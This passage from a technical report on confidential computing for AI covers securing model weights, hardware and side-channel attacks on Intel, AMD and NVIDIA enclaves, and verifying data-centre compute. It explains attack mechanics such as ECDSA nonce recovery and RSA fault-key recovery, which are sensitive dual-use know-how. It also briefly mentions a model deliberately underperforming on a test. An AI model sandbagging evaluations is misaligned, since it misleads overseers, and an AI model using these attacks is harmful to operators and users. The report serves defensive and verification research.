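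On this evidence, no GPU on sale in 2026 fully meets RAND's conditions even for SL4. SL5 demands much more, including eight independent layers of security and, except for production use, storage on a completely isolated network. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029, and they urge developers to approach chip makers now because new hardware protections take years to design. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were only finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, though the companies do not publish their security levels.

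RAND's SL4 also has a safeguard for when the enclave fails. Hardware limits how much data can leave the protected machines, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 KB a second, which is roughly 400 tokens of text a second. One eight-GPU server in Asad and Grunseid's tests generated nearly 4,000 tokens a second, so a limit this strict would severely restrict a busy public service. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits are practical. The limits seem better suited to a model that only the developer's own researchers use.

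### Closed models on other people's hardware

Some developers have put closed models on other organisations' machines without depending on enclaves. In 2025, OpenAI's engineers carried the weights of its o3 model into a US national laboratory by hand and installed them on an air-gapped supercomputer, according to Replicated, which helps software makers deliver products to customers' own servers. Phones and other electronics are banned there, so the building's physical security provides much of the protection.

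Google has gone furthest in using enclaves to keep model weights from the operator. In *A Partnership Made for Data Control*, Dell announced that Gemini would become available in customers' data centres in the second half of 2025, with a licence for each server. In May 2026 NVIDIA reported that Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers with Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. DataCentreNews UK identified the models as Gemini 3 Flash, so the offer may not have included Google's largest model.

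Cirrascale offers Gemini on connected or air-gapped machines, according to its *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful*. In an article on longform.social, Driggers, speaking for Cirrascale, says the machine keeps the model in memory, never on a hard drive, and switches itself off if it detects an intrusion. A thief who removed the drives would therefore find no weights. An attacker who could read a running machine's memory without triggering the shutdown would still have to defeat the enclave.

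Other announcements are less definite. NVIDIA said in May that SpaceXAI would bring its latest models to customers' Dell servers, also with confidential computing. OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Dell to bring Codex, its coding agent, to "hybrid and on-premises" environments. ServeTheHome listed OpenAI, but not Anthropic, among the developers making their leading models available on premises. However, DataCentreNews UK describes Codex as connecting to Dell's data platform, which would not require OpenAI to move its weights off its own servers.

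### What encrypted weights do not prevent

A customer can copy much of what a model does without seeing its weights, by sending it many prompts and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. Developers usually defend against it by limiting each account's use and watching for suspicious patterns. Confidential computing on a customer's site makes this defense harder, because in NVIDIA's design the developer sees neither prompts nor answers. At 4,000 tokens a second, one server could produce about 340 million tokens of training data a day. The developer could put a limit or a detector inside the enclave, where the customer can't remove it, but it would have to work without a human looking at the conversations.

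Encryption also doesn't protect copies made before the weights were encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training and backups outside their design, and note that one insecure backup can defeat it. For the most dangerous models, they suggest that the developer either harden its training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights once it has an encrypted copy, or train inside a TEE. Using a TEE slowed training by 10–13% in most of Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU tests. RAND recommends keeping weights in a few centrally managed places so that researchers can't make their own copies.

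Finally, whoever approves enclave images can approve a malicious one. If an engineer signs a program that leaks the weights and then adds the program's measurements to the policy, the hardware will attest it correctly and the key service will release the key. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not cover. RAND's SL4 calls for a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that handles the weights take effect, so that several people can see a change and block it. The key service could also require signatures from people in different organisations, so that a dishonest engineer would need an accomplice.

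The customer's data face the same risk, because in NVIDIA's design the developer supplies the image, and NVIDIA does not claim to protect against a malicious image. The customer can restrict the machine's network connections or ask for an independent audit before letting the machine handle any records.

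## Attacks that have worked, and what protection remains

A key service releases a model's key to any machine with a valid attestation report, and a phone sends private messages on the same evidence. Anyone who can forge a report can therefore obtain the key and the messages. Since 2025, researchers have forged reports for Intel and AMD machines. How far an attacker gets depends mostly on what access they have. Someone who can open the server's case can defeat protections that still hold against an intruder in the host's software. Someone on the network can learn something about a conversation without any access to the server.

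### Why encrypted memory leaks

The memory controllers in Intel's and AMD's server processors use deterministic encryption. In simplified form,

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

The same data encrypts to different ciphertext at different addresses because the formula includes the address. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so if a CVM writes the same 16 bytes to the same address twice, the memory chips receive the same ciphertext twice.

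Suppose a program writes each patient's test result, "yes" or "no", to the same block of memory. Someone watching the wires between the processor and the memory sees only two different ciphertexts, so once they know one patient's result, they can infer everyone else's. This works only for data with few possible values. A long patient history would hardly ever repeat exactly, so an observer could not read it this way. Cryptographic keys are much more exposed, because programs process them in small pieces.

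Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs resisted this kind of attack because their encryption also included a value that changed with every write:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, counter, data)

The processor then has to track the counters and prevent anyone from resetting them. Early enclaves used a hash tree partly for this purpose, and the tree limited their size. If each node covers eight nodes below it, 512 MB of memory needs eight levels and 1 TB needs twelve, and one read may require several checks. Intel dropped this protection on servers to raise the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), which calls the change a step back. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for countering physical attacks, notes that Intel has discontinued the PC version too, partly because of its performance.

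### Attacks on the memory bus

Four recent attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. A passive interposer only copies the traffic, while an active one interferes with it.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used a passive interposer on Intel servers with older DDR4 memory. Keysight (2025) describes how the researchers wrote known values to memory and built a dictionary matching each value to its ciphertext. They used it to recover the key that Intel's quoting enclave uses to sign quotes. SC Media reports that recovering the key took less than 45 minutes. The researchers could then forge quotes that looked genuine, which threatened Phala, Secret and Crust, three blockchain networks that relied on SGX. On Crust, a storage network, a dishonest operator could fake the proof that a machine was storing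 files, according to SecurityWeek.

TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. They built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

Their attack on Intel's attestation needed only one signature, because of how ECDSA works. Each signature uses a new secret number k:

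s = (h + r × d) / k mod n

Here h is the hash of the message, d is the private key, n is a public constant, and r and s together form the signature, which is public. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

d = (s × k − h) / r mod n

The signing program fills a small table with precalculated values, then looks up entries according to the bits of k. An observer can record the ciphertext of each entry as the program writes it and later recognise which entries the program reads, and the sequence of reads reveals k.

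Chuang and colleagues obtained the key that certifies a machine's quoting enclave, from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign an attestation report for any software on any computer, even if no enclave was running.

NVIDIA's attestation did not stop them either. The CVM's software has to check that the GPU's report comes from the GPU in use, so this goes unchecked when the CVM's report is false. The researchers ran a chat interface for a language model without any TEE, presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, and passed both parts of the attestation. They used dstack, Phala's software for running containers in TDX, and conclude that every application built on it was affected.

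Some attacks worked without forged reports. All the validating machines in Secret's network shared one master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a different key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network. They also extracted signing keys from a CVM on AMD's Zen 5, despite AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature. This feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop an attacker from reading the memory bus directly.

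Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an active interposer. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the startup checks, and then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. The researchers say this lets an attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented an active attack on DDR5 memory. An interposer drops writes to memory, so the old data remain and still decrypt correctly, and the missing write goes undetected. The researchers used this on TDX to put a CVM into debug mode and forge attestation reports. The device runs at the memory's full speed, which makes it harder to notice than TEE.fail's equipment. An attacker can install it in minutes but also needs control of the server's software.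 SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a cost of under $200 and a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Affected | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Passive, up to $1,000 | Intel SGX | Stolen attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Active, about $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Corruption or replay of protected memory |
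| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Passive, under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Stolen Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD CVM |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Active, under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Control of CVMs and forged reports on TDX |

### Who is responsible for physical security?

Intel and AMD reply that physical attacks are outside their threat models. Intel points out that it said so in 2021, when it introduced this kind of memory encryption. It says the encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay by someone with physical access. Intel therefore did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. When TEE.fail appeared, Intel (2025) said its position had not changed. SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue fixes.

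Hardware makers rely on the operator to keep the server physically secure. Chuang and colleagues reply that this does not match how people use the technology. Many services adopt enclaves precisely so that users need not trust the operator. Some blockchain networks admit any machine with a valid attestation report, even one in its owner's bedroom.

Intel is right that it documented the limit on protection against physical attacks, but few users will ever read the processor's documentation, and under the industry's own definition a TEE protects against anyone with physical access. A service that tells users "not even we can read your chats" is making a promise that the chip maker has declined to support. The Confidential Computing Consortium has the more modest aim of making attacks by the machine's owner uneconomical, but that is also hard to defend when the equipment for an attack costs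 less than a laptop.

Interposer attacks are less of a concern with a large cloud company than with an anonymous operator. A dishonest technician at a big data centre would have to get past guards, cameras and colleagues, and the company would risk its business if it carried out the attack itself. A state that runs its own data centre faces neither obstacle.

However, a data centre's guards don't protect a client that accepts any genuine chip. An attacker can extract a key from a server at home, and then only has to attract or divert the client's connection to use it.

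### Checking which machine it is

Services can respond by checking the machine's identity or location as well as its software. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing such checks.

The simplest version is a list of approved processors. A key service releases secrets only to chips on the list, so a key extracted from an attacker's own server is useless. Apple's hardware ledger for Google Cloud applies the same idea to a whole fleet, and Meta logs the certificates of its chips. These lists work only if somebody trustworthy inspects the machines and controls who can add to the list. An attacker who extracts a key from a listed machine can forge reports in its name until somebody notices and removes the machine from the list.

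*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a proof of location, which is meant to show that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known data centre without the user having to recognise each chip. Chuang and colleagues also cite a project of the same name. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines, so that an attestation report is endorsed by both the chip maker and the organisation that physically controls the machine.

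Both methods again require users to place some trust in the operator. A proof that the server is in Google's data centre protects users from a hobbyist with an interposer, but not from Google. This may be acceptable to the doctor, since the remaining risk is a deliberate physical attack by a large company or its staff. The proof is less useful to anyone who adopted an enclave because they distrust that company.

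Even if nobody has stolen a key, a client needs to know where the enclave is. Checking that the session's key belongs to an enclave tells the client that a genuine enclave somewhere holds the key, but not whose enclave it is. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems included WhatsApp's Private Processing.

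Better memory encryption would address the cause, but no server processor on sale appears to offer it. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the encryption in existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026. Intel offers an optional mode that adds an integrity check to encrypted memory, which it says can give additional protection. The check would make altered data easier to detect, but it would probably not stop TEE.fail, which alters nothing, or DDRop, which leaves an old block in place with its still valid check value.

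In the meantime, programmers can protect particular secrets. WireTap suggests putting enough unpredictable data in every encrypted block that ciphertexts stop repeating. This could protect a signing key, but programmers would have to do it in every program that handles one. The attack on Secret Network shows that fixing only Intel's own enclaves is not enough.

### Someone who controls the host's software

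A rogue administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, can attack without physically tampering with the hardware. CVMs are meant to stop such attackers, so Intel and AMD treat a successful attack as a vulnerability and try to fix it. Two flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP show how this process works, and a third shows where it fails.

In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD's processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. A running program uses a register called the stack pointer to find its working data and its place in the code. The researchers found an undocumented setting that let the hypervisor shift this pointer inside a CVM, even though it could not read the CVM's memory. The program would then use the wrong data or continue at the wrong place. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections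 on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), the researchers used the flaw to log in without a password and to run code in the CVM's kernel.

They also recovered an RSA private key from one faulty signature. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s how an error can reveal such a key. The public number n is the product of two secret primes, and programs usually calculate the signature s separately for each prime to save time. A correct signature on a message m satisfies s^e = m mod n. If an error spoils only one of the two calculations, then

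gcd(s^e − m, n)

is one of the secret primes, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Dividing n by it gives the other prime, and with both primes anyone can work out the private key.

AMD rated StackWarp medium severity and released updates for its main server processors in July and October 2025, before the researchers published. The attack depends on hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core, so operators can also turn that feature off for their most sensitive CVMs.

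Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, attacks a server while it boots, when AMD's Secure Processor sets up SEV-SNP's table of which CVM owns each memory page. The motherboard's firmware sets some of the routes that memory traffic takes inside the chip. AMD treats that firmware as untrusted but still relied on it to lock those routes afterwards. Malicious firmware could leave them unlocked and misdirect the Secure Processor's writes, so that the table never received its proper contents even though SEV-SNP reported that it had started correctly.

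After that, the host could read and change any CVM's memory. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time. The researchers switched on debug mode in a CVM that had already passed attestation, and they made a malicious image pass as a trusted one. They confirmed the flaw on Zen 5, and AMD also lists firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4. AMD had known about the flaw since August 2025, about eight months before it became public. Anyone who found it independently during that time could have used it against unsuspecting customers.

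Customers can insist on patched firmware, because outdated firmware cannot obtain the signing key for a newer version. A client that requires a patched version should therefore reject a machine still vulnerable to Fabricked. Clients lose this protection if they accept outdated firmware, as the *OpenPcc* prototype does on Intel machines.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that undermines this remedy on EPYC Milan, AMD's Zen 3 server generation. The researchers took control of the Secure Processor and extracted the seed from which the chip derives its signing keys. An attacker with the seed could presumably calculate the key for any firmware version, including one that fixes the flaw. An update may prevent further thefts, but it cannot change a seed stored in the chip's fuses. Clients would have to reject any chip whose seed had been stolen, and since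 they cannot tell which chips those are, cautious clients may prefer to reject the whole generation.

In November 2026, The Hacker News reported two more attacks that expose data in SEV-SNP machines (*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*). Mior also lets the host change memory and forge attestation reports.

Intel's TDX has also been attacked, so the run of AMD flaws does not show that TDX is safer. *Proof of Cloud* cites TDXploit, a 2025 study in which researchers attacked TDX by interrupting a CVM after each instruction and by observing the processor's cache, the small fast memory that programs share. Both methods reveal traces of what a program is doing without decrypting its memory. A host may not even need a flaw in the chip if it can change a setting that nobody measured, as the WhatsApp auditors found.

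### Another tenant on the GPU

Some cloud companies let several customers share one GPU. Each customer's programs should be unable to reach the others' memory, but a weakness in the memory chips, called Rowhammer, can break that separation. Memory cells store bits as small electric charges. If a program accesses one row of cells rapidly and repeatedly, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and may turn a 0 there into a 1, or the reverse. The program can thus change data it has no permission to access.

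*GPUHammer* (2025) first showed this on an NVIDIA graphics card, the RTX A6000. Changing a single bit could reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy from as much as 80% to below 1%. The most damaging changes turned the highest exponent bit of a weight from 0 to 1. In the models' 16-bit number format, this multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and far outweighs those around it.

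Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same weakness to steal data in *GPUBreach*. They changed bits in the GPU's page tables, which record where in memory each program's data are. Redirecting an entry to another page table let an attacker's program rewrite its own permissions and then read or change everything in the GPU's memory. They read cryptographic keys and a language model's weights on an A6000. They then took over the host computer, so the attack endangers operators who rent out a whole card as well as customers who share one.

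The researchers had switched off error correction (ECC), which reduces speed and takes up some memory when it is on. They found two cloud companies that left it off by default. NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence. It can repair one wrong bit in each small block of memory and detect two, which was enough while bit flips were rare.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to access the memory rows next to the target much more often than earlier attacks did. With ECC off, the attack caused between roughly 73,000 and 378,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At these rates, two or three flips sometimes occur in the same block.

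Three bit flips can cause error correction (ECC) to miscorrect the data without reporting an error. Lin and colleagues found one exploitable case on an A6000 with ECC on and used it to gain full control of the host. Double flips were more common. ECC detects them, but the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, and the attack needs less than one millisecond. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and gaining control of memory then took under two minutes.

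In August, NVIDIA advised operators to combine ECC with the IOMMU, which limits what a GPU can access in the host's memory, and to use data-centre GPUs where security matters most, according to a summary by OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research. NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. That fits the double-flip attack, which needed the IOMMU to be off, but the triple-flip attack worked with it on, so following the advice reduces the risk without removing it.

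Confidential services mostly use Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which have different memory from these cards. The stronger protection is that confidential mode assigns a whole GPU to one CVM, so there is no other customer whose memory an attacker could disturb. This holds regardless of how well the memory resists Rowhammer. Users of a chat service do share a GPU, but they send it text, and Rowhammer requires attackers to run their own programs.

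The other difference is that the H100 and the data-centre versions of Blackwell use stacked memory called HBM, while the vulnerable cards use GDDR6. GPUHammer caused no bit flips on an A100 with HBM, and GPUThor caused none on an A30, which also has HBM, or on several newer cards with GDDR6. But these tests did not cover Hopper or Blackwell. The HBM in those GPUs has error correction built into the memory chips, which hides single flips but may mishandle larger errors. An NVIDIA notice cited in *GPUBreach* suggests that several generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell, though none of these studies has shown an attack on either.

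### Someone watching the network

The doctor's internet provider, or anyone running the Wi-Fi in a hospital café, can see encrypted traffic between the doctor and the AI service. Encryption hides the words but barely changes their length:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + constant

The size and timing of network traffic reveal more about a chatbot than about most websites because many chatbot services send an answer one token at a time. If each token travels separately, an observer can see its length and arrival time. Researchers have used sequences of token lengths to reconstruct plausible versions of the answers.

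In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether the pattern of encrypted traffic also reveals a conversation's topic. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings, mixed in about 11,700 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers to pick out the topic from packet sizes and timing, though sizes alone were usually enough. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of flagged conversations that were on the topic with the share of on-topic conversations that were flagged.

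McDonald and Bar Or also project that, for 17 models, an observer could find at least 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms even if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. This projection is uncertain because the test was small. For several models, the share of alarms that are correct falls abruptly from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to find half of the target conversations. One false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary test questions would produce that drop. A test of that size cannot rule out false alarms among 10,000 conversations, let alone millions. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

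The classifiers' high scores are still a good reason for concern. An observer who already suspects a particular person does not face odds of 10,000 to one, and can combine evidence from many conversations. More training data improved the attack on the model studied in most detail.

They tried three defences, each on a version of GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
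|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The differences look small but matter when the topic is rare. In the main test, at the 10,000-to-one ratio, a model that scored 93.4% would have produced more than 40 false alarms for every correct one when the observer found a tenth of the target conversations. McDonald and Bar Or consider random padding sufficient against current methods, though better classifiers could change that. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted padding after the researchers reported the problem, and Cloudflare had done so earlier. Adding fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would hide much more, but would waste bandwidth and slow the answers.

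The study covered ordinary AI services, not ones that run in enclaves. An enclave doesn't by itself prevent this leak, because the encrypted answer still has to cross the same network. The relays that Apple and Meta use hide the user's address from the company, but the user's internet provider carries the traffic before it reaches the relay and knows whose connection it is. A hostile host can watch the traffic as it leaves the enclave, and Gu and colleagues found that it can also see some of the sizes and timings of transfers to the GPU. The padding therefore has to happen inside the enclave, before encryption, where a reviewer can check for it in the published code.

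### Which protections hold

In the table below, "holds" means that none of the attacks described here has defeated the protection.

| Attacker | Secrecy of prompts and weights | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Has physical access to the server in use | Fails | Fails on Intel SGX and TDX |
| Has physical access only to another genuine machine; client accepts any genuine chip | Fails if the attacker can divert the connection | Fails on Intel SGX and TDX |
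| The same, but client accepts only listed machines | Holds while the listed machines are secure | Holds while the listed machines are secure |
| Controls the host's software | Holds if patched | Holds if patched; fails for an EPYC Milan chip whose seed has leaked |
| Shares an RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 or A6000 | Fails, even with ECC | No confidential mode on these cards |
| Rents another GPU in the same data centre; victim uses Hopper or Blackwell in confidential mode | Holds | Holds |
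| Watches the network | Holds for the text; fails for the topic unless the service disguises its traffic | Holds |

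## Checking what a whole data centre computes

An attestation report describes only the enclave that produced it, even if nobody has broken the hardware. Showing that a data centre with thousands of machines runs no other computations takes much more evidence.

### Who wants this evidence

Most customers need to check only part of what a data centre computes. A company that pays for a particular model wants to know that the provider has not quietly swapped in a cheaper one. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) notes that customers currently have no reliable way to detect such a swap. Attesting the machine that answers the company's requests is enough to check for one.

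Regulators need more because they rely heavily on what AI companies report about themselves. They may want to confirm that the model a company tested is the one it deployed, and that the company is not running a more dangerous one internally. Ammann and Dalrymple compare this to the used-car market before the odometer, when sellers knew how far a car had travelled but buyers could not check (*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*).

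States that sign an agreement on AI would need the most checking. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, gives examples of rules that the United States and China might adopt, such as reporting every AI system during training and deploying only approved models, even internally. Neither country would accept such limits without a way to check that the other was following them.

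### Accurate, policy-adherent and complete

Gloria Z describes a common framework in which the operator declares its work, much as countries declare nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A declaration might state that a server used model M on input X at a certain time and produced output Y, with hashes in place of the model and the data. The declarations then have to pass three tests:

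- They are accurate if each job happened as described, with the stated model and the stated amount of computing.
- They are policy-adherent if each job followed the rules, for example by using an approved model with its safety filters on.
- They are complete if the computing they leave out is below a known, small limit.

Attestation can support accuracy, and together with a review of the code it can support policy-adherence. Completeness is much harder. Gloria Z illustrates this with a data centre of 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, whose operator hides 1% of the computing:

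100 GPUs × 10^15 operations a second = 10^17 operations a second

10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to 100 days. The strict threshold for training is 10^24 operations in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works and Gloria Z held a fellowship. The estimate is rough, since GPUs rarely run at full speed during training. At 40% of full speed, the hidden run would take over nine months. But it could be shorter if the operator used newer, faster GPUs or hid more than 1%.

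Attesting every declared enclave would not expose the hidden run, because a CVM cannot detect what is running beside it. NVIDIA's confidential mode assigns each GPU to a single CVM, so a hidden job could not share a GPU with a declared one at the same time. But the operator could exaggerate how long the declared job took and use the GPU for something else in the remaining time, or leave some GPUs undeclared. To rule out both, inspectors would need a full inventory of the chips and evidence of what each one was doing at all times.

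### Measuring the computing that took place

Resource accounting means comparing the declared work with physical signs of how much computing was done. Electricity use and network traffic differ between training and inference, so a large hidden training run might show up in either. Ruiloba Portilla warns that the link between a chip's power use and its workload is complicated, and considers such measurements best suited to detecting large violations. A hidden 1% of the work could easily fall within the margin of error. Counters inside the processor give more detail, but Gloria Z points out that attackers have used them to extract secrets from enclaves.

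Inspectors can also use a memory challenge to test what a machine holds in memory. They ask for randomly chosen pieces of the data that the operator claims to have loaded, and they time the answers. Cankaya estimates that a server can read its own memory in about 70–200 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes 1,000–2,000 nanoseconds, so a late answer would suggest the data were somewhere else. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can tell the memory of two servers apart this way.

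A variant of this test clears out hidden data. Inspectors fill all of a machine's memory with random numbers, which cannot be compressed, and then ask the machine for samples. If it returns them all in time, it has no room left for an undeclared model. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the main memory of a whole group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives.

### Running an agreed test inside an enclave

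An attested evaluation is narrower and measures how a particular model performs on a particular test. The enclave runs the test and signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test. The developer doesn't have to reveal the weights, nor the evaluator the questions. Keeping the questions secret matters because a developer could train a later model on them, even by accident, and make its scores meaningless.

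In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe a protocol that also covers what happens after the test:

1. The evaluator and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The developer and the evaluator check an enclave's attestation report, then send it the model and the test in encrypted form.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall score.
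4. It signs the score and the hashes, and publishes them in a transparency log.
5. When the developer later offers the model to users, a second enclave checks the model's hash against the log before loading it. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the score.

The final step prevents a developer from testing a safe model and then deploying a different one, provided that users' software checks the statement.

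Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, without a GPU. To save memory, they used a version of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 4 bits per weight. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary GPU ran the uncompressed model at 202 tokens a second and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. By these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Their summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that ratio is for a CPU without an enclave.

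The compressed model also scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the original. The protocol lets a developer prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but a gap this large shows that one model's score is only a rough guide to the other's.

Protected GPUs make attested evaluations far more practical. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside organisations had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own set on harmful content in a Singaporean context. The tests used PySyft, software developed by the nonprofit OpenMined.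 In a 2024 trial of PySyft, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic had used only public material, running the small, old model GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*).

The technical report on the Gemini pilot, *Double Blind Evals* by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), describes machines with one H100 each, so the model presumably fits into 80 GB of GPU memory. Google has not published the model's size. The report puts the overhead below 5% but cites a 2023 publication for this figure.

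Each side may also want to hide some of its code from the other. The software allows this if the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A developer can write most inference code this way, because a model is largely a series of standard operations such as adding and multiplying arrays.

The TEE.fail attack extracted an attestation key from an Intel server without Intel's help, so Trask and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees. The attack is especially relevant to the pilot because Google owned both the model and the cloud that the evaluators relied on to keep their questions from Google. The pilot is good evidence that large organisations will accept the method, but the method does not protect the questions against a determined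 physical attack by the operator.

Enclaves can also produce evidence about how a developer made a model. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, attest training, fine-tuning and chat sessions on Intel TDX and an H100. Training data are often too large for the enclave's memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and the operator could alter them there. The researchers solve this by hashing each record as the program reads it and combining the hashes in a way that does not depend on the order. In simplified form,

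dataset hash = H(record 1) + H(record 2) + H(record 3) + …

If the operator changes a record, the total no longer matches the hash of the declared dataset. The reported overhead is less than 11% for common operations. The threat model also excludes physical attacks.

An enclave does not improve the test itself. If a model recognised the test and deliberately did badly, its score would be correctly signed but misleading.

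### Proving an answer without an enclave

Zero-knowledge proofs, such as those FlashProve creates, can tie an answer to a particular model without anyone having to trust the operator's hardware. They still take a lot of computing, but the cost has fallen quickly:

| System | Model | Cost of proving |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | 81 million parameters | About an hour on 128 processor cores, with a terabyte of memory |
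| zkLLM (2024) | Llama, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one A100 GPU for 2,048 tokens |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 72 times the GPU capacity of ordinary serving |

Cankaya, who supplies the two older figures, shows that even slow proofs are useful if inspectors ask for proofs of only a random sample of requests. In one example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed, 100 GPUs could prove about 10,800 requests a day. If all the proofs succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. A request in this fleet takes about a second of GPU time, so at FlashProve's ratio a proof would take about 73 seconds, and nine GPUs could do the work of those 100. The comparison is rough because the two systems ran different models.

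These proofs work with whole numbers, while GPUs round fractions at every step, so the proved answer may differ slightly from the one the user received. zkLLM's version of the 13-billion-parameter model predicts text almost as well as the original, but inspectors could not use it to reproduce recorded traffic exactly. The proofs also cover only the requests that the operator reveals, so they cannot show that the declarations are complete.

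### Can rival states trust the same chip?

Gloria Z argues for building on commercial enclaves. An inspector would check a data centre's attestation reports in much the same way as a phone does when it connects to a private AI service. The companies that run such services already have a commercial reason to fix attestation problems. A treaty could add requirements to equipment that companies have already installed, which would be easier than persuading them to buy something new.

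*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending today's piecemeal attestation of CPUs, GPUs and network chips to a whole data centre. Tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls would show that nobody had interfered with the equipment. Aarne considers much of the technology available but not standardised, and governments cannot require it until a standard defines it.

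Ammann and Dalrymple also want verification to rely on hardware, but on new hardware. They would add a "guarantee processor" to AI chips and seal both in an enclosure that erases its secrets and disables the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimate that a three-year programme costing about $30 million could develop the design far enough for industry to take over. Unlike Gloria Z, they do not expect companies to build what is needed on their own, at least not in time. The record supports them on physical security, since chip makers have sold confidential computing for years while excluding physical attacks from their guarantees.

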